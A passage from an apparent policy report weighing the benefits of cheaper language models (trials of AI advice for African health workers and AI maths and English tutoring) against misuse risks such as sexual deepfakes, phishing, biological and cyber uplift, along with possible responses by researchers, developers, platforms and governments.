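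After using the model, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, and after 95 percent of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. The physicians, however, found errors in 63 percent of the revised plans, compared with 64 percent of the original ones. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38 percent, but the number of useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

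The results for laboratory testing were also mixed. Workers ordered malaria tests for 54 percent of the patients in this comparison before reading the comments and 50 percent afterwards, though under 3 percent had both symptoms and a positive test. They ordered more tests for anaemia and urinary infections but did not detect significantly more cases.

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's decisions as towards them. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the helpful ones. The model also had only the information that the worker had noticed and typed. When the researchers gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the workers'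 plans and the physicians'.

Academic physicians who read the notes for 59 selected patients found errors in 63 percent of the original plans and about 48 percent of the revised ones, but the physicians who had examined those patients saw no significant difference between the two sets of plans. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may know more about the long-term risks of conditions such as high blood pressure. Alternatively, the physicians who examined the patients may have had a better idea of what a particular patient would do. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about any study in which experts only rate written answers.

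### Answers for community health workers

Much of the most favourable evidence comes from studies of that kind. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Experts used 11 criteria to score the answers that five language models and local doctors and nurses gave to a random sample of 506 questions. Google's Gemini 2 Flash had the highest average score in English, 4.56 out of 5, and across the study it scored 0.83 points higher than the doctors.

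A model's answer in English cost about a third of a cent, compared with $3.80 for a nurse's and $5.43 for a doctor's. The researchers think the human figures are too high because they paid consultancy rates. The scoring may also have favoured long answers. Doctors and nurses scored about 4.0 for avoiding irrelevant material but under 3.4 for including everything important, which suggests they answered more briefly than the experts wanted.

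*Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* found a similar pattern with 507 written cases from Kenya. Models scored higher than clinicians on nine of 11 criteria and cost about 1 or 2 cents per case, compared with $3.35 for clinicians. Neither study measured patient outcomes.

*New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025), from the global health nonprofit PATH, describes a trial of advice for health workers who have only a basic phone. In Kano and Oyo states, 100 workers can call a free number, describe a case, and hear a spoken answer from a language model, which has to run on a server. Medical experts read the transcripts the same day and call the worker back if an answer was unsafe. Recruitment began in June 2025 and was due to continue until the hotline had handled about 3,000 consultations. PATH doesn't appear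 to have published the results yet.

### Models on the health worker's phone

EaseHealth, an app from Crane AI Labs, is the offline tool that has come closest to everyday use. Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda* describes a five-day test at 15 health facilities. The app runs MedGemma 4B, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, entirely on an Android phone with 8 GB of memory, and takes about 40 seconds to respond. The 268 health workers who agreed to take part recorded just over 87 assessments, or about one for every three workers.

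The test had no comparison group and produced no data on patients' health. Google's account describes one case, in which a midwife used the app during a difficult four-hour delivery. The app listed eclampsia, a dangerous complication, as a possible risk, and the midwife checked, ruled it out, and delivered the baby safely. This shows that the app can run in a working delivery room, but the birth might have gone just as well without it. Crane AI Labs also found that most of the workers' own phones had too little memory for the model.

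An offline model has no fee per question, but the phone it runs on costs money. If a suitable phone costs $200 and lasts three years, and a worker uses the app for five patients a day on 250 days a year, the phone costs about 5 cents for each of the 3,750 patients. The Kenyan clinics, which already had computers, paid 4 cents per patient for GPT-4o. Privacy and poor connections are therefore stronger reasons than cost to use an offline tool.

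Okenla, John and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, describe an offline assistant that their organisation, HelpMum, built for pregnant women, new mothers and health workers in Nigeria, using a small model called Gemma 4 E2B. Clinicians accepted its answers to 147 of 150 questions from HelpMum's own doctors. On a phone with 6 GB of memory, the median answer took 14.3 seconds. A smaller model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, was faster but more often lost track of what the user had said earlier.

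Only 20 of the 150 questions concerned emergencies. Even if the assistant answered all 20 acceptably, its true failure rate in emergencies could be as high as 14 percent. The assistant can also look up passages in a set of approved medical answers on the phone. When the researchers compared answers to 74 questions with and without these passages, the passages improved 11 answers and made four worse. Another seven got lower ratings for no clear reason, and 52 were about the same.

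A similar tool for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar is further from use. According to *MAM-AI* (2026), all the evidence on its quality comes from tests scored by other language models. It works only in English, though its users speak Swahili, and its developers measured its speed on a single high-end tablet. They say the most important evidence still missing is a study with midwives.

### Tutoring that raised test scores

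Results in education are better. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly chose half of the 48 maths classes to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons, and pupils worked in pairs on a tablet or computer. The other classes had ordinary maths lessons, and the Gemini classes got no extra teaching time.

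The Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or almost twice the estimate. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote the tests and calculated the scores without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

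Pupils who were already good at maths benefited most. The effect rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation increase in a pupil's starting score. On those figures, the effect was about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for a pupil one below. This pattern weakens the argument that cheaper models will mainly help those furthest behind. Google and Fab AI suspect that poor reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held the weaker pupils back.

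The model need not cost much in such a programme. Pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages. If half of these were Gemini's, and each reply used 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens with no extra reasoning, the replies would cost about $1.56 for each of the 871 pupils in the Gemini classes at the prices of GPT-6.2 Astra, a flagship model. With GPT-6 Luna, they would cost 2 cents per pupil. A $100 tablet shared by two pupils costs $50 per pupil, so further falls in the price of inference would save such a programme very little.

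Rori, the WhatsApp maths tutor, needs only a cheap phone. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested it in 11 schools from a private school network in Ghana. Pupils in five schools used Rori for an hour a week during study periods, while pupils in the other six had study periods without it. Between February and August 2023, scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.1 points in the Rori schools and 2.1 points in the others, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that the programme could cost as little as $5 per pupil a year, including phones, mobile data and model fees.

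This result is less certain than it looks. The researchers assigned whole schools to Rori but analysed the pupils as if each had been assigned separately. If a tenth of the variation in pupils' progress was between schools, the margin of error would more than double, and with only 11 schools the 95 percent interval would just include zero. Thirty percent of pupils in the Rori schools missed the final test, compared with 20 percent in the other schools. The Rori pupils also got an extra hour of maths a week, which might have helped them even without AI.

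Rori also relies less on its language model than Gemini does. It has a fixed course of more than 500 short lessons, and the model's main job is to let pupils type freely instead of choosing from buttons. A small model might manage that. J-PAL's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings* describes plans for another study of Rori in 24 schools, including some run by the government. (J-PAL is a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes.)

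The World Bank's trial in Nigeria randomly assigned secondary pupils either to practise English with a chatbot in after-school sessions over six weeks or to a group with neither AI nor after-school sessions. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a sample of 759. The chatbot was Microsoft Copilot, which ran GPT-4 in the cloud. The World Bank's researchers reported a gain of 0.23 standard deviations in English, which combines the effect of the chatbot with the effect of more time spent on English.

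### When a chatbot lowers exam scores

A chatbot can also make pupils learn less. In a trial at a Turkish high school, one group practised maths with ordinary GPT-4 and another with a version instructed to act as a tutor. Pupils with ordinary GPT-4 did 48 percent better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without help, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* gives the loss as 0.19 standard deviations and finds almost no difference (0.01) for pupils with the tutor version.

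Both versions used the same hosted model, so the harm came from how pupils used it rather than from a lack of capability. A pupil using a free chatbot alone on a phone gets something closer to the ordinary version. But the Turkish pupils also had maths teachers. A pupil with no teacher has less learning to lose by relying on a chatbot, and none of the trials covered here has tested that case.

Two newer studies of older students are more encouraging. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters and found that AI tools instructors designed for their own courses improved students' results in supervised exams. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school. But it treated differences of up to 0.25 standard deviations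 as equivalent, which is about the size of the whole effect in Sierra Leone.

### Farm advice and other public services

*Small AI, Big Results*, a United Nations University blog post, says that Nuru, the leaf-diagnosis app, is cost-effective for farmers in Kenya, but it gives no figures for harvests or incomes. A correct diagnosis helps only if the farmer can find and afford the treatment, so a trial would have to follow the crop to harvest to show whether the app helps.

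Ask Viamo Anything, a voice service from the company that runs the Nigerian hotline, takes questions about farming, health and education. According to Techsoma, the service turns a caller's speech into text, passes the text to a language model along with material about the caller's country, and reads out the reply. Researchers could judge demand from the number of calls, but they would have to follow up with callers to learn whether the advice helped.

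Tools that help people claim benefits should be easier to evaluate, because researchers can count the money people receive, but they would also have to count the money people lose through wrong answers. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 eligible people would claim a $300 benefit without help. A tool that persuades another 100 to apply brings in $30,000. If it also wrongly tells 25 of the original 500 that they don't qualify, those people lose a total of $7,500. The net gain is $22,500, but 25 people are worse off than if they had never asked. Legal advice carries a similar risk, since someone who is given the wrong deadline can lose their case.

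### Small and large models on the same questions

The offline tools would be more promising if small models knew as much as large ones. In African languages, they are a long way behind. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, tested about 120 models on what a primary teacher needs to know about a language to teach reading, such as whether two letters stand for one sound. They grouped the models by the smallest kind of machine that could run them:

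| Where the models can run | Average score in English | Average score in Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and tablets | 47% | 24% |
| Workstations | 61% | 41% |
| Cloud only | 91% | 79% |

The phone average covers only 11 models, and the workstation average only four. The best phone-sized model, Qwen3.5 9B, scored 91.7 percent in English and 51.9 percent in Kiswahili. Gemma 4 E2B, which HelpMum uses, scored 73.0 and 40.7 percent. Experts told the researchers that a trained Kiswahili teacher would probably score 80 to 90 percent. So the same small model can give acceptable answers about pregnancy and still be too weak in Kiswahili to help teach children to read it.

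Real tools would probably do worse than these scores suggest. Lelièvre and colleagues tested nearly all the models at 16 bits per weight, but a phone would normally run a 4-bit version. They also asked the questions in English, which is easier for a model than working in Kiswahili throughout.

Among hosted models that cost no more than 10 cents per million tokens, the best scored 96.4 percent in English but only 69.6 percent in Kiswahili, while the strongest models scored above 90 percent in both. An English reading tool can therefore already use a very cheap model, but a Kiswahili tool needs an expensive one and would benefit if today's strongest models became as cheap as the small ones.

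Even a large model can fail in a local language. In Rwanda, the average score of four of the five models fell by only 0.15 points when the questions were in Kinyarwanda, and they still beat the clinicians. But the fifth, Meditron-70B, a medical model with 70 billion parameters, gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda. Answering in Kinyarwanda also took about 30 percent more tokens, which raised the cost per answer by a quarter.

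Results also depend on the task. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model it tested did better in English than it did on average across 14 African languages. But Gemini 2.0 could identify the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda or Amharic about as well as in English. Translation was much harder for the models.

On the written medical cases from Kenya, the differences between models were smaller, and MedGemma's scores overlapped with those of GPT-4.1 and o3. But MedGemma comes in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, and this result may not apply to the smaller one, which fits on a phone. Compression can also harm medical conversations more than exam answers, as the tests of Llama 3.1 8B in the previous section showed.

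### What wrong answers cost when nobody checks them

Checking a model's answers costs far more than generating them. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, a model would produce roughly 15 million answers a year. At 0.44 cents per answer in Kinyarwanda, generating them would cost $66,000. Rutunda and colleagues paid experts $9.17 per assessment and calculate that checking every answer at even a tenth of that rate would cost over $13 million a year.

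If, for illustration, 1 percent of those answers were unsafe, health workers would receive 150,000 unsafe answers a year. In the Kenyan trial, physicians reviewed a sample of the assistant's red alerts, where the stakes are higher than usual, and judged 1.1 percent of the advice to be unsafe and inappropriate and another 3.1 percent somewhat so. A health ministry could check one answer in a hundred for about $140,000 a year, which would reveal a rising error rate but miss nearly all the individual mistakes.

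A trained person who reads the advice may not catch the mistakes either, as happened with the workers in Kano. The officers in Kenya seem to have made the opposite error, often not following good advice. Physicians rated 92 percent of the red-alert advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but officers fully followed only 20 percent of it. The physicians considered 72 percent of the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified.

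The harm from wrong advice also has to be compared with the mistakes people make without a model. The physicians in Kano estimated that patients would have lost an average of about 42 days of healthy life each under the workers' original plans. The model's comments reduced that loss by an estimated six days, but the margin of error was 29 days either way, so the study can't show whether the comments helped or harmed patients on this measure.

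Mistakes, like misuse, are harder to find when a model runs offline. Every question to the Nigerian hotline passes through a server, so its experts can call a worker back within hours. HelpMum's offline assistant can synchronise data when the phone reconnects. If that data included past answers, staff could review them, but too late to help in an emergency.

The main studies compare as follows. Effects on learning are in standard deviations (SD), and a dash means that no comparable cost is available.

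| Study | Sample | Where the model ran | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics, Kenya | 9,691 patients | Hosted | No significant effect on treatment failure | 4 cents per patient |
| Clinics in Kano, Nigeria | 660 patients | Hosted | Little or no improvement in care plans | – |
| Health workers' questions, Rwanda | 506 questions | Not on a phone | Models scored above clinicians, no patient outcomes | About 0.4 cents per answer |
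| Telephone hotline, Nigeria | 100 workers | Server | No published results found | – |
| EaseHealth, Uganda | 268 workers | On the phone | No outcome data | No fee, needs an 8 GB phone |
| HelpMum assistant, Nigeria | 150 questions | On the phone | 147 acceptable answers, no patient outcomes | No fee, ran on a 6 GB phone |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils | Hosted | +0.26 SD in maths | – |
| Rori, Ghana | 477 pupils | Hosted | +0.36 SD in maths | About $5 per pupil a year |
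| After-school English, Nigeria | 759 pupils | Hosted | +0.23 SD in English | – |
| GPT-4 for maths practice, Turkey | 839 pupils | Hosted | −0.19 SD with ordinary version, −0.01 with tutor version | – |

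## How to weigh the harms against the benefits

Weighing a new efficiency method requires estimating how much benefit and how much harm it would add. The trials in clinics and schools and the counts of deepfakes don't measure this, because most of those benefits and harms would exist without the method.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing harms, designed to judge the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, lists the existing defences, looks for evidence that the open model adds to the risk, considers how hard the added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including Musser's cost analysis. An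 incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but on its own it can't show that open models increase the risk.

The same steps work for an efficiency method. Suppose a new one halves the cost of running a model without reducing its quality:

| Step | Sexual deepfake videos, made at home | Propaganda posts, checked by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone makes a video of a classmate or colleague | An agency floods social media with posts |
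| Risk without the method | People already make such videos, but each takes twice as much computing time | Agencies can already write posts with a very cheap hosted model |
| Existing defences | Takedowns and laws, but no provider sees the request | Social networks remove fake accounts |
| What the method adds | Up to twice as many videos from the same computer | A saving of less than 0.1 percent per post |
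| Defending against the addition | Hard, because the software runs privately | Existing defences still work |
| Main uncertainty | Whether computing time limits the makers | Whether agencies will stop checking posts |

The same method can add a lot to one kind of misuse and almost nothing to another, so a single verdict on misuse as a whole would be more misleading than informative.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that the added risk from open models varied by threat. They judged that open models considerably increased the risk of sexual deepfakes, because people can adapt such models to depict a specific person and run them on a laptop. They saw little added risk from automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. Their view of software flaws now looks dated. In 2024 they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully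 used open models this way, but by October 2026 GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox's published fixes. They also assumed that defenders would keep having better tools than attackers, but that depends partly on how developers release their models.

The framework has no step for trading benefits against risks, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. A decision about an efficiency method needs one.

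### A worked comparison

Under the demand formula from an earlier section, halving the price multiplies use by 2^e, where e is the price elasticity. The net effect of the method is then

b × B × (2^e₁ − 1) − h × H × (2^e₂ − 1),

where B and H are the numbers of helpful and harmful uses before the method, b is the value of a helpful use, h is the damage from a harmful one, and e₁ and e₂ are the elasticities of helpful and harmful use. All the numbers below are invented:

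- People make 1,000,000 helpful and 10,000 harmful uses of the model each month (B and H).
- A helpful use is worth 10 cents to society, and a harmful use costs it $5 (b and h).
- Extra uses do as much good or harm as earlier ones.
- The method halves the cost of every use, and every user gets the full saving.

| Elasticity, helpful uses | Elasticity, harmful uses | Extra helpful uses | Extra harmful uses | Net effect per month |
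|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1,000,000 | 1,487 | +$93,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 414,000 | 4,142 | +$21,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 149,000 | 10,000 | −$35,000 |

Whether a method that makes language models cheaper does more good than harm depends on how strongly helpful users and misusers respond to price, and on how much harm each misuse does. The method does net damage if a harmful use costs society more than $67 when helpful users respond more strongly, or more than $1.49 when misusers do.

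Many people would refuse to put a dollar figure on the harm of a sexual deepfake, but they can still compare the number of helpful and harmful uses. The method adds 672 helpful uses for each harmful one in the most favourable case and 15 in the least favourable. However, the person shown in the deepfake is seldom among the people helped.

The table leaves out what existing users save. If each use costs 1 cent before the method, helpful users save $5,000 a month, which is too little to change any of the signs.

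The weakest assumption is that extra uses matter as much as earlier ones. Someone with money to spare would already have bought any answer they valued at more than the old price of 1 cent, so the extra answers they buy now are worth less than that to them. Extra uses are worth more where a tight budget held people back, as in a poor clinic, or where somebody else benefits, such as a patient. Extra harmful uses may also be worth little to the misuser, but the person in an extra deepfake can suffer as much as any earlier victim. So the assumption probably overstates the benefits relative to the harms, except where the new users couldn't afford to pay before.

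Elasticities also depend on how much of the total cost goes on running the model. For small price changes,

elasticity to running cost ≈ running cost's share of total cost × elasticity to total cost.

Suppose a 1% fall in total cost increases every kind of misuse by 1% (an elasticity of 1). A 1% fall in running cost then increases misuse by about 0.87% for the $3.46 video clip in the section on misusers' costs, 0.29% for the automated phishing email, and almost zero for the propaganda post that a person checks. Helpful uses also respond less when running cost is a small share of their total cost, as in a tutoring programme that spends most of its money on tablets.

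### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

Estimates of how users as a whole respond to price differ widely. *State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2026) compared models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. But better models tend to cost more and attract more use, so this comparison understates the effect of price.

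Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided that problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. Their preliminary short-run price elasticities were just above one. These estimates probably overstate how much total use would grow if prices fell, because a customer who moves to a cheaper host counts as extra demand there.

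Switching also makes the most dramatic example harder to interpret. After OpenAI discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026, daily use on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold for the mid-sized Terra and 13.8-fold for the small Luna, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Most of the market share the two models gained came from other companies' models.

Halving the price raises use by 4 percent if the elasticity is 0.06, and more than doubles use if it is 1.1. None of these studies separates misusers from other customers, and they cover only hosted models, not models run on private machines, where compression matters most.

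The other quantities are no better known. Trials have measured the value of a few services, such as tutoring in Sierra Leone, but not of a typical use of a model. Counts of misuse include only what researchers can see. Heiding and colleagues assume that an attacker earns $136 per successful phishing attack, but this is not an estimate of the victim's loss. No published study seems to have measured how misuse changes with the cost of running a model, although that response alone can change whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

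### Rare and severe harms

Adding up harms and benefits works well for spam, fraud and sexual deepfakes, where many uses each do limited harm. It works badly for a biological attack or a major cyberattack, because the harm from one success could outweigh the benefits of millions of ordinary uses. For those attacks, the main question is whether a model that many people can run privately is capable enough to help an attacker.

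Suppose one person in 10 million would attempt a biological attack if they had a competent guide. If a million people can run a model privately, the expected number of would-be attackers among them is 0.1. If compression lets 500 million people run it, the expected number is 50. These numbers matter only if the model can get would-be attackers past the difficult steps. Developers call the level of ability at which a model could do this a capability threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

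*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found mixed evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons. One model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory work. Early experiments found little or no difference between people using AI and people using only the internet, but a more recent one found that models without the usual safeguards helped substantially on tasks that stand in for weapons work. Some experts argue that the need for equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still stops most novices. Several developers nevertheless added safeguards to their 2025 models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

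Those safeguards mostly protect hosted models. By August 2025 OpenAI was treating one of its models as having High capability in biology. If open-weight models trail by four to eight months in biology, as they do on general tests, comparable open-weight models were probably available to download by the spring of 2026, and some may now fit on a gaming graphics card. This extrapolation from general tests could be wrong, because a developer who filters dangerous material out of the training data could produce a model that is strong in general but weak in biology.

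OpenAI tested the worst case before it published gpt-oss, its open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with about 120 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The trained model still performed worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the High threshold, and it added little to what other open models could do. A home user would probably get less from the 20-billion-parameter version.

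Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk add up over successive model releases. The savings from many small efficiency papers add up in the same way. A finding that a new model adds little risk beyond that of other open models is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. A fixed risk threshold avoids this problem because the standard doesn't loosen with each release.

Efficiency research mostly affects how soon a capability above the threshold reaches ordinary hardware. The extra attempts that cheaper inference allows seem to matter less in biology than in hacking. Wallace and colleagues found that asking the model each biology question repeatedly and taking the most common answer didn't improve its scores.

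The open-weight models closest to the frontier in hacking were well behind it in mid-2026, and they are still too big for a home computer. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 percent in the test by UK AISI and CAISI, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. In October Moonshot introduced a successor, K3.1 Pro, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,500 GB at 4 bits per weight. A criminal group could rent enough hardware to run a model that size, but hardly anyone owns it.

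Moonshot also removed hacking-related material from the new model's training, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The company said it didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It kept the model's general coding skills. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, so removing this material may limit the model less than filtering out virology would limit a model in biology.

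Specialised AI tools for biology are a separate concern. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found 23 percent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. In another survey, only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards. Many of these tools need far less computation than a large language model, so the cost of running them was probably never much of an obstacle to misuse, and further efficiency gains would change little.

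### What researchers and developers could do

An efficiency researcher who worries about misuse could keep a method private, but this may delay misusers by only a few weeks. New compression and decoding methods appear every month, and one of them may soon deliver most of the same saving. If costs fall threefold a year and nobody else finds anything similar, withholding a method that halves them could delay misusers by about seven and a half months, the time costs would take to halve anyway. In either case, withholding the method would delay its benefits to clinics and schools by just as long.

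Companies also find savings without published papers. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in-house engineering let OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models three weeks after launch, and also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI says it finds such savings faster as its models improve. Withholding a generic method would probably achieve almost nothing. Withholding makes more sense when a method mainly helps one harmful use and no rival is close to finding it, for example a technique that speeds up only putting a particular person's face onto sexual videos.

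Testing compressed models for safety is cheap and barely delays anyone. The researchers who design compression methods could report refusal rates next to accuracy, which would expose copies like the ten in Kadadekar's audit. But someone has to do the testing, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers and users of open models have no settled division of responsibility for safety. Compression often adds a third party. A passing result also applies only to the file tested, and it won't stop a person who removes the refusals on purpose. For severe risks, a capability test is more useful, because it can show whether the version that fits on a gaming graphics card is still above the threshold.

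Developers could also release weights in stages, starting with a hosted model or with access for selected researchers. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue for this in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Because nobody can take back published weights, they argue that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish at first but may become safe once society has better defences. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* also rejects a simple choice between open and closed.

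Staging delays access for people who need to run a model themselves, such as a clinic with confidential records or a team adapting a model to Kinyarwanda. It also achieves little if an equally capable model is already available to download. A short stage may leave too little time to act on what testers find. Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish its weights by 4 November, which left outsiders at most 11 days to test it before the release became irreversible.

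The developers who most need to be cautious may also be the least likely to do so voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, two of which, DeepSeek and Mistral, publish their models' weights. Seger and colleagues want governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, for example through licensing or liability. But a rule in one country wouldn't bind developers in another, and a strict rule could leave users dependent on a few large companies.

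### What platforms and governments could do

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that anyone can stop image models from spreading, since many run on an iPhone or a MacBook. But they think it is feasible and warranted to act against versions adapted for sexual deepfakes, and against people sharing the resulting images. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete these models. Bengio and colleagues think deletion is a significant barrier for casual users, though not for motivated ones. Social networks can remove the images, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.

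These measures work however cheap the model is to run. Some of the evidence on them is discouraging, since people kept sharing deleted models through an archive, and activity moved to other forums when MrDeepFakes closed. But those studies followed people already committed enough to use such forums. Someone with a passing impulse to make a picture of a classmate may give up if the first few sites they try offer no way to do it. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

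Laws against abusive deepfakes also work regardless of what a model costs to run, and a credible penalty can be far larger than the price of an image. If one image in 1,000 leads to a $5,000 penalty, the expected cost is $5 per image, more than 80 times the 6 cents that some services charge. If only one in a million does, the expected cost is half a cent. So the effect depends heavily on enforcement, which is difficult when people share images anonymously or through encrypted messages. Activity on the forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied didn't fall after the US House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but that was before anyone could enforce it. Strict removal rules can also lead platforms to delete lawful images.

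Governments and model developers can give defenders against hacking a head start. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that, at the government's request, GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of trusted partners. If such a group includes the people who maintain widely used software, they can fix its flaws in the months before open models catch up.

But someone has to choose the partners, and large companies in rich countries are more likely to qualify than a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a neglected program. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help here because they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is a real benefit, and it depends partly on running costs. A volunteer probably won't pay $1,000 to check a program, but might pay $10.

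Restrictions can hurt defenders as well as attackers, because both use the same tools to find flaws. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. The ban on malware generators would do defenders little harm, but the limits on vulnerability tools could leave foreign companies with fewer ways to check their own systems. Bengio and colleagues say defenders in critical sectors are slower to adopt AI tools because there is no agreed way to check the tools' quality, while attackers can use whatever works. Early access for defenders would help more if governments also paid for these quality checks and for staff to install the fixes.
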